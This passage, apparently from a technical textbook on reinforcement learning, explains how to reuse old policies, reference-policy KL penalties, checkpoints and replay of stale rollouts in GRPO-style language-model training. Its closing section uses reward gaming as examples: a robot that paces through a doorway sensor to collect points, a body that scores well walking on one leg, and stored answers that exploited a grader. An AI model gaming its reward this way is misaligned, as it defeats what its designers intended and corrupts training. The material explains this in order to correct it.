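Here W_j is the average gain so far when using policy j, and the sum includes the policy now being learned. The parameter τ starts at 0, which makes all choices equally likely, and rises by 0.05 per episode. Suppose two old policies have gains of 0.20 and 0.02, and the new policy has a gain of 0.05. After 100 episodes, the agent uses the better old policy 53% of the time. After 500 episodes, if the gains haven't changed, it uses that policy 97% of the time. In practice, the new policy's gain rises as it learns, and the agent eventually chooses it most often.

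When the library contained nothing useful, the agent learned about as well as a purely greedy agent starting from scratch. This limits harmful transfer but doesn't eliminate it, since an agent that started with more random exploration did better than the greedy one.

### Deciding whether to store the new policy

After learning a task, the agent adds the new policy to its library only if

W_max < δ × W_new

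W_max is the best gain achieved while learning with an old policy's help, and W_new is the gain of the finished policy. The threshold δ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the delivery robot's library contains a mail-room policy and a workshop policy, and δ = 0.25:

| New destination | Finished policy's gain | Gain with mail-room policy | Gain with workshop policy | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
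| Kitchen | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.10 | Do not store |
| Roof terrace | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 | Store |

The mail-room policy already gives the robot a good enough start towards the kitchen. With δ = 0.5, the kitchen threshold would be 0.20, and the robot would store the kitchen policy too.

Fernández and Veloso ran 50 tasks in random order. With δ = 0.25, the library ended up with about 14 policies, roughly one per room. With δ = 1, it kept nearly all the policies learned. The average gain was above 0.2 in both cases, compared with about 0.12 without reuse, so most of the extra policies added little as starting points.

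The rule is based on whether the agent could relearn a task quickly, not on whether its old policies can already do it. A robot that visits the kitchen every day should keep its finished kitchen policy regardless of the rule. The experiments also changed only the goal. If the robot's knee weakens, an old policy may no longer guide it well even to a familiar room, and the agent has to measure the policy's gain again.

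### Distilling several policies into one

An engineer can also combine several stored policies in a single network through policy distillation. The engineer runs each old policy, called a teacher, on its own task and records its action probabilities, then trains a student network to reproduce them. The training loss can be the same as CLEAR's cloning penalty, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the recorded ones.

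The student can learn a poor policy when its teachers disagree. Suppose the mail-room policy turns left at a junction 90% of the time and the workshop policy turns right 90% of the time. If the student's input doesn't show the destination, the loss is lowest when the student turns each way half the time, which is bad for both deliveries. Adding the destination to the input removes the conflict.

AlphaStar used a similar input, which described a strategy from a human game. Its training also penalized moving away from the policy that imitated humans. DeepMind says this approach let one network for each race represent many strategies.

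The student still needs testing on every teacher's task before anyone deletes the teachers. If it matches its teacher on 99% of steps and its mistakes are independent, it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake.

### Penalising distance from a reference policy

Language-model training often keeps an old policy as an anchor. The algorithm maximises

reward − β Σ π log(π / π_ref)

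where π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen earlier model, the reference policy. The sum runs over the possible outputs. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that this version mainly penalises outputs that are likely under the new model but unlikely under the reference. If the new model raises the probability of a phrase from 1% to 50%, the divergence is 1.61. If it cuts the probability from 50% to 1%, the divergence is 0.64. The penalty therefore discourages gaining new behaviour more than losing old behaviour. CLEAR's penalty swaps the two policies in the divergence, so its values would be 0.64 and 1.61 respectively.

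Keeping an earlier policy as an anchor can also improve learning. In AlphaStar's smaller experiments, an agent that started from a policy that imitated humans reached a rating of 1,020. Continually penalizing the agent for moving away from that policy raised the rating to 1,400. Vinyals and colleagues used the penalty to keep the agent exploring human strategies that it might otherwise have abandoned before learning to use them well.

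The reference can also be a recent snapshot of the policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) tested GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each answer against others to the same question, with a penalty for moving away from the snapshot that had generated the latest answers. Without the penalty, training collapsed on tasks where rewards were rare and came only at the end. A recent snapshot limits how far the policy moves in one round, rather than over the whole run as an old one does.

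### Why ProRL replaces its reference

A fixed reference policy can eventually stop progress. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since been updated, the accumulated divergence from the reference dominates the objective after a few hundred steps and suppresses useful updates. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025) addresses this by periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the model and clearing the optimizer's state.

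Suppose correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0. The policy that best balances reward and penalty then has e^(1/β) times the reference's odds of a correct answer, where β is the penalty's weight. If the reference is right 10% of the time and β = 0.5, far higher than usual, the best policy is right about 45% of the time, and further training with the same reference cannot improve on that. Making this policy the new reference raises the limit to 86%.

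The penalty now measures only the distance from the new reference. For the policy that is right 86% of the time, that distance is 0.36, but its distance from the original model is 1.58. Repeated replacement can therefore let the model drift far from the original while the penalty stays small. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which uses the same technique, says the penalty also helps prevent overfitting to misleading rewards. If the model has learned a bad habit when it becomes the reference, the penalty will help preserve it. An engineer should keep the original model for comparison and test each new reference on old skills before using it.

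### Does distance from the starting model predict forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's old abilities than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, when both methods performed similarly on the new task. This held even without an explicit penalty for diverging from the original model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They tested the language model's old abilities on six unrelated benchmarks.

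The paper explains this by how far each method moves the model. Suppose a model gives correct answer A with probability 0.4, correct answer B with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer with probability 0.5. If training removes the wrong answer and keeps the ratio of A to B, their probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, and the divergence from the starting model is 0.69. Supervised training on a dataset that always gives B also produces perfect accuracy, but the divergence is 2.30. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, policy gradients lead to the correct policy closest to the starting model, a tendency called RL's Razor.

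To test the explanation, they trained small networks to classify digits as odd or even, then measured how much the networks had forgotten about recognising clothing. The KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, divergence explained 71%. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimise divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage comes from staying close to the starting model. On science questions, an algorithm that trained only on the model's own correct answers did about as well as GRPO, so learning from wrong answers was not the main reason for that advantage.

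The later *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, and a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot models that process images and language on a sequence of tasks. The models forgot little with reinforcement learning and much more with supervised training.

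In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found substantial forgetting with both methods when they trained image-and-text models on five recent tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. They argue that some earlier tests used datasets two to seven years older than the model, so the model may already have been trained on similar material and retained it more easily. GRPO's usual penalty failed to prevent the forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn.

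Luo and colleagues blame where the penalty measures divergence. A model can stay close to its reference on chart questions while its answers to medical questions change. They prove that the loss of average reward on an old task is at most

B √(H × D / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens and D is the average divergence per token on the old task. With rewards between 0 and 1 and 1,000-token answers, a divergence of 0.00002 limits the loss to 0.1. At 0.002 the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. The formula is thus more useful for showing where to measure than for predicting how much the model will forget.

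Shenfeld and colleagues prefer to measure divergence on the new task because nobody can list everything a large model could do before. But an engineer usually knows a few abilities that matter and can save prompts for them. The limit on forgetting in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) is also based on divergence over old prompts. Low divergence on the new task is a good sign, but it can't replace testing the abilities that matter.

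If the old training data are gone, a frozen model can generate substitutes. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes saving a copy of the model before each new task, sampling examples of earlier tasks from it and including them in training. Penalising divergence on these examples reduced forgetting the most, and the model's own samples could replace real pretraining data. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also got its best results by combining replay with a divergence penalty. Both papers used supervised training in their experiments, so it is less certain how well the approach works for reinforcement learning.

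### When to return to a checkpoint

If training has damaged the policy, an engineer can return to a checkpoint, a saved state of the training run. Going back is reasonable when an important skill stays below its accepted level, the value estimates diverge, or the policy becomes unsafe. If a physical robot behaves unsafely, the engineer should switch to a tested fallback immediately. If a score drops in a simulator, the engineer should repeat the test before going back. A fall from 90 to 80 successes out of 100 attempts, for example, is only about twice its standard error. A dip after a reset or at the start of fine-tuning may also be temporary.

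Restoring old weights doesn't remove the cause of the failure. If a faulty reward taught the robot to drag its foot, the restored policy will learn to drag it again unless someone fixes the reward. The old policy may also no longer suit the robot, since a checkpoint saved before the knee weakened was trained for a stronger leg.

If the robot has lost only one skill, the engineer can use the old policy as a teacher for that skill and keep the new policy's improvements. The robot could also switch to the old policy at the foot of the stairs, if that policy can start safely from there.

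A policy's weights are enough to run it only if its inputs have the same meaning as before. Many systems subtract an average from each sensor reading and divide by a standard deviation. With an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the network receives a speed of 1 as 2. If those statistics have since changed to 0.8 and 0.4, it receives the same speed as 0.5, and a sound policy may fall over. A checkpoint for further training should therefore include:

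- the policy, value and target networks, any averaged weights and the optimizer's state;
- the input statistics, exploration settings and current training step;
- the replay buffer, or an exact record of which stored data belonged to it;
- the versions of the reward function, environment, code and reference policy;
- the opponents and their win rates, if the agent learns through self-play;
- the test results that made the checkpoint worth keeping.

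The engineer should load a checkpoint and repeat its tests soon after saving it. Finding a missing file then causes much less trouble than finding it after the working policy has failed.

### Pruning the collection

Storage is rarely the main constraint on keeping earlier policies. AlphaStar's network had 139 million weights, so at four bytes each, 900 copies take about 500 gigabytes. Testing the copies against each other is much more demanding. Nine hundred players form about 405,000 pairs, and 100 games per pair would take about 40 million games.

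A stored player is a good candidate for deletion when a newer one does at least as well against every opponent that matters. Vinyals and colleagues give an example from AlphaStar, where player 40 was part of the league's equilibrium mixture for five days, until newer agents dominated it completely. A low average win rate is a poor reason to delete a player, because a specialist can lose to most opponents but still reveal a serious weakness in the main agent. *Navigating the landscape of multiplayer games* analysed 888 of AlphaStar's agents and found groups with similar results, including weak early agents and specialised exploiters. Keeping a few agents from each group would preserve more variety than keeping only the strongest, though the analysis did not test whether a pruned league trains equally good agents.

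Different kinds of stored policy call for different pruning rules:

| Use | Keep | Consider deleting |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Players that still beat the current agent, and a few from each distinct group | Near-copies that add no new challenge |
| Starting point | Policies that give some task a clearly better start than the rest of the library | Policies that another one can replace in every test |
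| Reference or fallback | The original model, the current reference and the last policy that passed all tests | Intermediate copies with no unique skill |

Before deleting a policy, an engineer should check whether another use still depends on it. A robot's first walking policy might be too weak to be a useful training opponent and of little help in exploring new rooms, but still be the only policy that can climb stairs. It is also worth keeping one policy from before each major change to the robot's body or reward, in case the change is reversed. Archiving unused policies is safer than deleting them, since it removes them from routine tests without losing skills that no other policy has.

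## Reusing old outputs when training language models

Language-model training usually discards a rollout (a complete answer or task attempt) after a single update, whereas DQN's buffer keeps each transition for 250,000 updates. The standard algorithms, policy gradients, need either fresh data or a correction for old data, and that correction gets worse quickly when an answer runs to thousands of tokens. Off-policy methods with a value network, such as SAC, could replay old data more freely, but *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* finds them largely unexplored for language models.

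### How GRPO uses an answer

Much of this training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and a checker gives each one a reward r, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

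If one of the eight answers is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. If four are correct, each correct answer's advantage is 1 and each wrong answer's is −1. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero.

The update makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Like PPO, GRPO weights each token by its importance ratio and clips the ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. For example, once a token in an answer with a positive advantage has become over 20% more likely than when the model wrote it, that token stops contributing to the update.

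Even standard GRPO is slightly off-policy. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) point out in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* that most systems generate a large batch of answers and split it over several updates, typically four. By the fourth update, the answers come from a model that is three updates old.

Keeping answers for longer raises a problem that DQN does not have. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* that a stored advantage compares an answer with others that the same model wrote, so an engineer can't refresh it without generating the whole group again. A correct answer that was rare for an early model may be routine for the current one, but its stored advantage is still 2.65.

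Researchers still try to reuse old outputs because generating new ones takes a lot of time and resources. *ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026; a different Tian) cites an estimate that writing answers takes around 80% of training time. If stored answers filled half of each batch and the updates took as long as before, the total time would fall to 60%. Agents that use tools need even more resources. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent that makes eight attempts at each of 128 questions, with up to five searches per attempt, so one round of training can require over 5,000 searches.

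### Deliberate replay and unavoidable delay

In a synchronous system, the trainer waits until the model has finished its slowest answer. An asynchronous system avoids this wait by generating answers on some processors while others update the model. The trainer still uses each answer once, but the model has changed since the answer was generated. An engineer can switch replay off at any time, but removing this delay means making processors wait. In ReFlow's tests on eight processors, waiting took up to 60% of a training step.

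ReFlow mixes fresh, delayed and selected replayed answers in its batches, and adjusts the mix during training. It processed up to 2.06 times as many samples per second as other systems, with similar or better final performance. Not all of the gain comes from replay, because ReFlow also moves processors between writing answers and training as needed. Replay alone can slow learning and worsen the final result, as it did when the same team simply reused a fixed share of the previous step's answers.

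The delay builds up both while a model writes an answer and while the finished answer waits to be used in training. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) measure the two separately in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*. Suppose a model writes an answer in four equal parts under versions 100, 101, 102 and 103, and the trainer uses it at version 108. When the answer is finished, its tokens are on average 1.5 versions old. It then waits for another five versions, so its average total lag is 6.5 versions.

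A limit on the total age of stored answers can remove the hardest problems from training, because hard problems tend to need long answers, and long answers accumulate more delay while the model writes them. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) also warns that timeouts and maximum-delay rules can favour short answers. A cap on the number of stored answers cannot replace an age limit, because it does not limit how far off-policy the answers become (*LoongSage*, 2026).

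Li and colleagues' system, PACE, discards answers only when too many are waiting. If 150 finished answers are in the queue and the target is 100, it aims to reject a third. In measuring an answer's age, it counts waiting time in full, but counts writing time less if the model's probabilities for the text have hardly changed. At the same running time, PACE's average validation accuracy was 18.7% higher than with unfiltered asynchronous training. It matched synchronous training with 47.1% less processor time. Under a simple age limit, raising the permitted lag slowed early learning in an 8-billion-parameter model, most of all at a lag of eight versions.

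### How many old answers still count

The effective sample size (ESS) gives a way to express how much drift reduces the value of stored data. It is the number of fresh answers that would give an equally precise estimate. Let ρ be the importance ratio of a whole answer. For n stored answers,

ESS = n / (1 + Var(ρ))

The average of ρ over the old model's answers is 1, because multiplying each old probability by ρ gives the new probability, and the new probabilities add up to 1. The variance is therefore the average of ρ² minus 1, so

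ESS = n / E_old[ρ²]

One factor of ρ turns an average over the old model's answers into an average over the current model's:

E_old[ρ²] = E_current[ρ] = E_current[e^(log ρ)] ≥ e^(E_current[log ρ])

The inequality holds because the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average. The final exponent is the KL divergence of the current model from the old one, which gives

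ESS ≤ n × e^(−KL)

Ma and colleagues derive the same bound in a different way. At a KL of 1, at most 37% of the samples remain effective. At a KL of 2, at most 13.5% do, so a thousand stored answers count for no more than 135 fresh ones.

Old outputs may be less useful than the bound based on KL divergence implies. If the old model chose one of two answers 90% of the time and the current model chooses it 10% of the time, the KL divergence is 1.76, so the effective sample size (ESS) is at most 17% of the number of old outputs. The actual ESS is 12%.

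This KL is measured over the whole answer, so small changes add up. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, an average of 0.002 per token adds up to 2. Changing a choice between two equally likely words to 53% and 47% gives a KL of about 0.002.

### FreshPER's fading priorities

Prioritised replay draws some stored items more often than others. In April 2026, Ma and colleagues proposed FreshPER, which reduces the priority of each rollout as it ages:

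priority = (|r| + ε) × e^(−age/τ)

ε is a small constant that keeps priorities above zero, and age is the number of updates since the model produced the rollout. With the default τ of 500, a priority halves every 347 updates. A rollout with a reward of 3 that is 1,000 updates old has a priority of about 0.41, which is lower than a fresh rollout with a reward of 0.5 would have. When the buffer is full, it drops the rollout with the lowest priority.

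In each round, the model trains on its fresh rollouts and then on two batches from the buffer. Ma and colleagues used REINFORCE++, a policy-gradient method without a value network, so their results don't show how FreshPER would work with GRPO. The table gives each method's best score during training.

| Task | Fresh data only | Prioritised replay, no decay | FreshPER | FreshPER's gain over fresh data |
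|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions with web-style search | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 | 46% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 | 18% |
| Sokoban box-pushing puzzle, simple | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 | 367% |
| Sokoban, hard | −0.842 | −0.847 | −0.512 | not meaningful |
| FrozenLake navigation, text | 0.297 | 0.281 | 0.305 | 3% |
| FrozenLake, images | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 | 133% |
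| Geometry questions with diagrams | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 | 1% |

Prioritised replay without decay did worse than no replay on all seven tasks. Its priorities never fall, so rollouts with large rewards or penalties keep dominating the batches long after the model has changed. This is good evidence that priorities need to decay.

The size of FreshPER's advantage over fresh data is less certain. Sokoban scores run from −1 to 3, so the 367% gain is a rise from 37% to 83% of the range. FreshPER also made more updates per round, and no run applied the extra updates to the fresh rollouts instead. The smallest gains may be noise, since in a separate test on FrozenLake with text, FreshPER with the default τ peaked at 0.266, below training on fresh data. Replay did not help on two easier tasks that the model could already do or learned quickly.

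The best τ depended on the task. On simple Sokoban, the peak was 2.30 with τ = 500, 1.50 with τ = 1,000 and −0.90 with τ = 1,500. On FrozenLake with text, τ = 1,000 and τ = 1,500 both did better than τ = 500.

The decay formula assumes that KL grows in proportion to age, which Ma and colleagues call a heuristic. This is plausible if successive updates point in unrelated directions. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the distance the weights have moved, and a random walk covers a distance proportional to the square root of the number of steps. If the updates keep pointing in the same direction, KL grows with the square of the age. A KL of 0.5 after 100 updates would then become 2 after 200 instead of 1, and the bound on the ESS would fall to 13.5% instead of 37%.

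### A strict age limit for GRPO

Yoo and colleagues delete stored answers that pass an age limit. Each of their batches contains all the fresh answers with a nonzero advantage, plus half as many from a buffer. In tests with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, a limit of 10 training steps worked best, since a shorter limit leaves fewer answers to replay and a longer one keeps older ones.

The buffer stores answers individually instead of in groups, and the algorithm draws those with large positive or negative advantages more often. If only one answer in a group of eight is correct, the algorithm draws it about 2.6 times as often as any of the others.

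| Model size | GRPO | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 11.18% | 11.79% |
| 1.7 billion | 15.86% | 16.46% |
| 4 billion | 27.77% | 29.43% |

These are average accuracies on five mathematics tests. The gains were small, and at the largest size, runs varied by about as much as the gain. At that size, accuracy also fell below ordinary GRPO's, to between 26% and 27%, when the algorithm drew whole batches from a mixed pool of fresh and old answers.

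The limit of 10 steps and the τ of 500 updates come from different algorithms and tasks, with different definitions of a step, so they don't necessarily conflict. Neither number is a safe default for another system.

### RLEP: replaying a finished run's successes

Old answers can also come from a better model than the one being trained. In *RLEP* (July 2025), Zhang, Fu and colleagues first trained a model in the ordinary way and had it write 64 answers to each question. They stored the correct answers, then restarted training from the original model, using 16 fresh answers and 2 stored ones in each group.

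Adding stored correct answers helps when the new model can't yet solve a problem. If all 16 fresh answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from them under ordinary GRPO. Adding two correct answers gives each of them an advantage of 2.83 and each wrong answer −0.35, so the model moves towards a solution it hasn't found. RLEP's importance ratio compares the model with its own recent version, not with the finished model that generated the stored answers, so the method works more like imitation than like a correction for old data.

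On the 2024 AIME competition, the new run matched the first run's best accuracy after 135 steps instead of 380. The best accuracy rose from 38.2% to 39.9% on that competition, from 19.8% to 22.3% on the 2025 AIME, and from 77.0% to 82.2% on AMC 2023. Replaying wrong answers as well brought no measurable benefit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models' mistakes vary too much for old ones to be useful.

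RLEP's speedup excludes the compute used for the first run and its 64 answers per question. The method is most attractive when an engineer already has a finished run and wants a better one. FreshPER and the 10-step buffer are instead meant to save work within a single run.

### Correcting answers thousands of tokens long

GRPO's separate ratio for each token is only an approximate correction. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (a different group from PACE's), bound the resulting error in the update. The bound is proportional to

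e^D − 1, where D = Σ |log ρ_t|

and ρ_t is the ratio of token t. If each of 1,000 ratios differs from 1 by 0.1%, D is about 1 and the expression is 1.7. If they differ by 0.2%, it is 6.4. This is a worst case, because changes in opposite directions can partly cancel.

Clipping limits the damage from old outputs by dropping tokens whose ratios have moved too far, but it also loses their training signal. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), clipping works for small drift, but when the data is very stale, the update can be tied to an outdated, weaker policy. Truncated importance sampling keeps the tokens and caps their weight, often at 2, so that a ratio of 1.5 is unchanged and a ratio of 10 becomes 2.

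Li and colleagues propose a random test instead. A token passes with probability ρ_t/M, where ρ_t is its ratio and M is the largest ratio of any possible token at that position. Tokens that pass get a weight of 1, and the rest keep their ratios as weights. The paper claims that this introduces no bias, because the accepted tokens follow the current model's probabilities. But the rejected tokens no longer follow the old model's probabilities, so their ratios no longer correct for the difference between the two models. If the old model chose two words equally often and the current one chooses them 80% and 20% of the time, the method gives them about 65% and 35% of the total weight. The paper reports consistent gains across several algorithms, so the lower variance may be worth this bias.

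### How the learning rate affects collapse

A model's drift depends on the number and size of its updates. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, training two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Every S updates, they copied the trainer's weights to the processors that wrote the answers. The learning rate η sets how far each update moves the weights. The table shows how many updates each run made before its reward collapsed. The results were the same for both models.

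| Learning rate η | S = 8 | S = 16 | S = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | stable | stable | 320 |

Runs were stable when S × η, where η is the learning rate, was 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less, and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. The largest stable learning rate is therefore roughly proportional to 1/S.

Suppose an engineer has a stable system with S = 8 and η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ and wants to copy the weights a quarter as often. Raising S to 32 at the same learning rate leads to collapse after 160 updates. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter, 5 × 10⁻⁸, brings Sη back to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. Song and colleagues tested this setting on the larger model, and training was still stable after about 1,400 updates. However, the smaller updates slow learning, which offsets some of the time saved by copying less often.

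Halving the learning rate to 10⁻⁷ would only delay the collapse. The run would improve at first and then fail at update 320, so a 300-update trial would miss the collapse. In every run that collapsed, the number of updates before collapse times the learning rate was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, regardless of S. An 8-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern at S = 16, but the product was twice as large.

The fit is less exact than it looks. Song and colleagues recorded collapse only at multiples of S, so with S = 32 they could not distinguish a collapse at update 5 from one at update 30. They ran most settings only once, although three runs of the larger Llama model at S = 32 gave the same results.

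They explain the collapse as a feedback loop in which stale data reinforces the direction the model is already moving in. This explanation depends on conditions they assume but do not prove. If it is right, KL divergence would grow faster than FreshPER assumes, and FreshPER's priorities would fade too slowly in the runs that most need protection.

### The negative updates that cause collapse

In May 2026, Tian, Xie and Wei found that much older answers can remain useful. Their method, μ-GRPO, generates enough answers for 1,024 updates at a time, while standard GRPO generates enough for about four. The trainer still uses each answer once, but the last ones used come from a version of the model more than 1,000 updates old.

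With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, training on answers this old dropped more and more tokens and levelled off early. With a range of 0 to 5, the model improved quickly and then collapsed. The old answers therefore contained useful information, but also something that harmed the model.

Tian and colleagues traced the damage to answers with a negative advantage. Training makes the tokens in such answers less likely, and the ratios of some fall below 0.0001. Suppose some of these tokens form an odd phrase near the start of a wrong answer. The current model would almost never write the phrase, so it would almost never reach the text after it. But given the phrase, the model may continue much as before. The later tokens then have ratios near 1, and GRPO keeps pushing their probabilities down.

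Removing only the extremely unlikely tokens did not prevent the collapse, but removing only the other tokens that followed them did. μ-GRPO's simpler default is to ignore the whole answer if it has a negative advantage and any token's ratio falls below the threshold.

μ-GRPO matched or beat standard GRPO's average accuracy on four of five models, and it trained 1.53 times as fast on average across all five. The largest speedup the paper highlights is 2.2 times. Song and colleagues' boundary is for GRPO without such a filter, so an engineer who adds one has to measure the boundary again.

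Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) also found in *BAPO* that negative updates dominate training on stale data, partly because wrong answers tend to be longer. Performance got worse when the updates included more low-probability tokens from bad answers, and improved when they included more from good answers. Their method adjusts the clipping range at each update until good answers contribute a chosen share of the update.

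### Four setup faults that changed a result

Comparisons between these methods are easy to get wrong. In October 2026, Pan (2026), in *Probe the Harness*, described how his own new method first appeared to beat truncated importance sampling in two training systems. He then found four faults:

| What the logs showed | What was wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No tokens clipped | The code compared the model with its own recomputed probabilities, so every ratio was 1 | Log ratios against the probabilities recorded when the model wrote the answer |
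| Three separate runs of the older method | All three used the same order of questions | Compare the first questions in each run |
| Data of the intended age | The first 33 updates reused one batch | Count the distinct batches |
| A loss that trained normally | Two versions of the new method did not match their equations | Calculate the loss by hand on a fixed example |

Correcting the first fault made the most difference. When the answer-writing model got new weights every 96 updates, a run that supposedly used PPO's clipping fell below 30% accuracy, but its clipping had never been active. Truncated importance sampling, which used the correct ratio, ended between 76% and 79%, level with the new method. In the second system, truncated importance sampling reached about 68% accuracy once each update used a new batch. The new method still led there, at 75% to 77%.

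Pan adds three checks on the comparison as a whole: finding the range in which the older method is stable, comparing runs in pairs that share a seed, and verifying every claim against the code. His models were small, but none of the faults depends on model size. The scaling-law experiments used the same training software, verl, so anyone repeating them should confirm that clipping is active.

Pan's runs also show that the value of S × η at which training collapses differs between systems. With new weights every 64 updates and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, three uncorrected runs lasted 100 updates without collapse, even though their S × η was 40 times the value at which the Llama runs collapsed.

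### Setting an age limit

No study has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step draws on the results above.

1. With every answer, store the model version, each token's probability at the time of writing, the reward and a batch number. Run Pan's checks before comparing anything.
2. Train with fresh answers only, using at least three seeds. This gives a baseline for accuracy and its normal variation.
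3. Group stored answers by age and estimate each group's effective sample size as (Σρ)²/Σρ². Four equal ratios give 4, while ratios of 4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.2. For long answers, this number can be tiny even when corrections for single tokens still work, so use it to see how fast the data ages. It can also look too good if the old model never wrote the kind of answer that the current one prefers.
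4. Try age limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates with the same learning rate. Keep all the fresh answers in every batch, and add old ones to them.
5. In an asynchronous system, limit the time that finished answers wait in the queue first. Compare the length and difficulty of the discarded answers with those of the rest, in case the limit is removing hard problems.
6. If the answer-writing processors will get new weights less often, lower the learning rate in proportion.
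7. Run the best two settings for the full planned length. Choose the one with the higher validation accuracy for the same running time, and if they are level, take the shorter limit.

One measurement that helps to catch a bad limit is entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of the next one. Xi and colleagues found that entropy fell faster and clipping increased as data became staler.

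| Measurement | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Falls much faster than in the baseline | Shorten the limit, and check whether negative updates dominate |
| Share of tokens clipped | Climbs steadily with age | Shorten the limit or lower the learning rate |
| Share of tokens clipped | Exactly zero although the data is old | Check which probabilities the ratio uses |
| Reward on fresh answers | Drops suddenly | Return to a checkpoint from before the drop and reduce S × η |
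| Validation accuracy | Falls while reward rises | Stop replaying and check whether the stored answers exploited the grader |

The reward has to come from fresh answers, because stored rewards reflect an older model. Even if early readings are steady, the run may not stay stable. Song and colleagues also tracked how closely successive updates pointed in the same direction, but near the boundary this measure gave a clear warning only shortly before the collapse. Because the warning can come so late, frequent checkpoints are worth the storage they use.

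## Correcting or removing experience that teaches the wrong behaviour

An age limit doesn't remove recent experience stored with the wrong reward, such as a bad answer that a grader scored too highly. Training on it can teach the wrong behaviour even if the environment hasn't changed.

Suppose the delivery robot earns 5 points each time it passes the sensor in the mail-room doorway. The designer meant to reward deliveries, but the robot learns to step back and forth through the doorway without a parcel, earning points each time. The designer then corrects the reward so that the robot earns points only once per parcel. Every transition recorded before the correction still carries the old reward, and an off-policy algorithm will keep training on those transitions.

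### PEBBLE: relabelling the whole buffer

Some systems change their rewards many times by design. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, trained simulated robots from human preferences. A person watches two one-second clips of the robot and picks the better one. A reward model, which is a network that assigns a reward to each step, learns to predict the choice:

P(person prefers clip A) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

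R_A and R_B are the total rewards of clips A and B. If R_A is 3 and R_B is 2, the predicted chance that the person prefers clip A is 73%. If people keep choosing clip B, training raises B's rewards relative to A's.

Each round of comparisons changes the reward model, so the rewards already in the buffer no longer agree with it. An earlier preference method avoided this problem by training on-policy and discarding old data. Lee and colleagues wanted to reuse the data, so they trained with SAC and corrected the buffer as they went:

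1. For the first 10,000 steps, the robot explores without any human feedback. It earns an internal reward for reaching states that differ from those in the buffer.
2. A person compares pairs of clips, and the reward model trains on the answers.
3. The algorithm computes a new reward for every transition in the buffer and overwrites the old one.
4. SAC trains on the relabelled buffer while the robot collects more data. After a while, the process returns to step 2.

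Even the recordings from the exploration phase, which first carried a reward for novelty, become training data for the real task.

Lee and colleagues tested relabelling on a simulated four-legged robot, with ten runs per version and 1,400 comparisons. A program that knew the true reward made the comparisons in place of a person. Relabelling greatly improved performance, and adding the exploration phase made learning faster and the final gait better. On three locomotion tasks, the full method with 1,400 comparisons did as well as SAC trained directly on the true reward.

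In this test the old rewards were wrong because the reward model was still learning, not because the robot had found a loophole. The paper's closest example of a loophole is a simulated two-legged body that got top scores from its standard reward while walking on one leg. An agent trained on 200 human comparisons walked on both legs. But that agent had never learned to walk on one leg, so the result doesn't show that relabelling can remove an exploit a robot has already learned.

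### When the record is too thin to relabel

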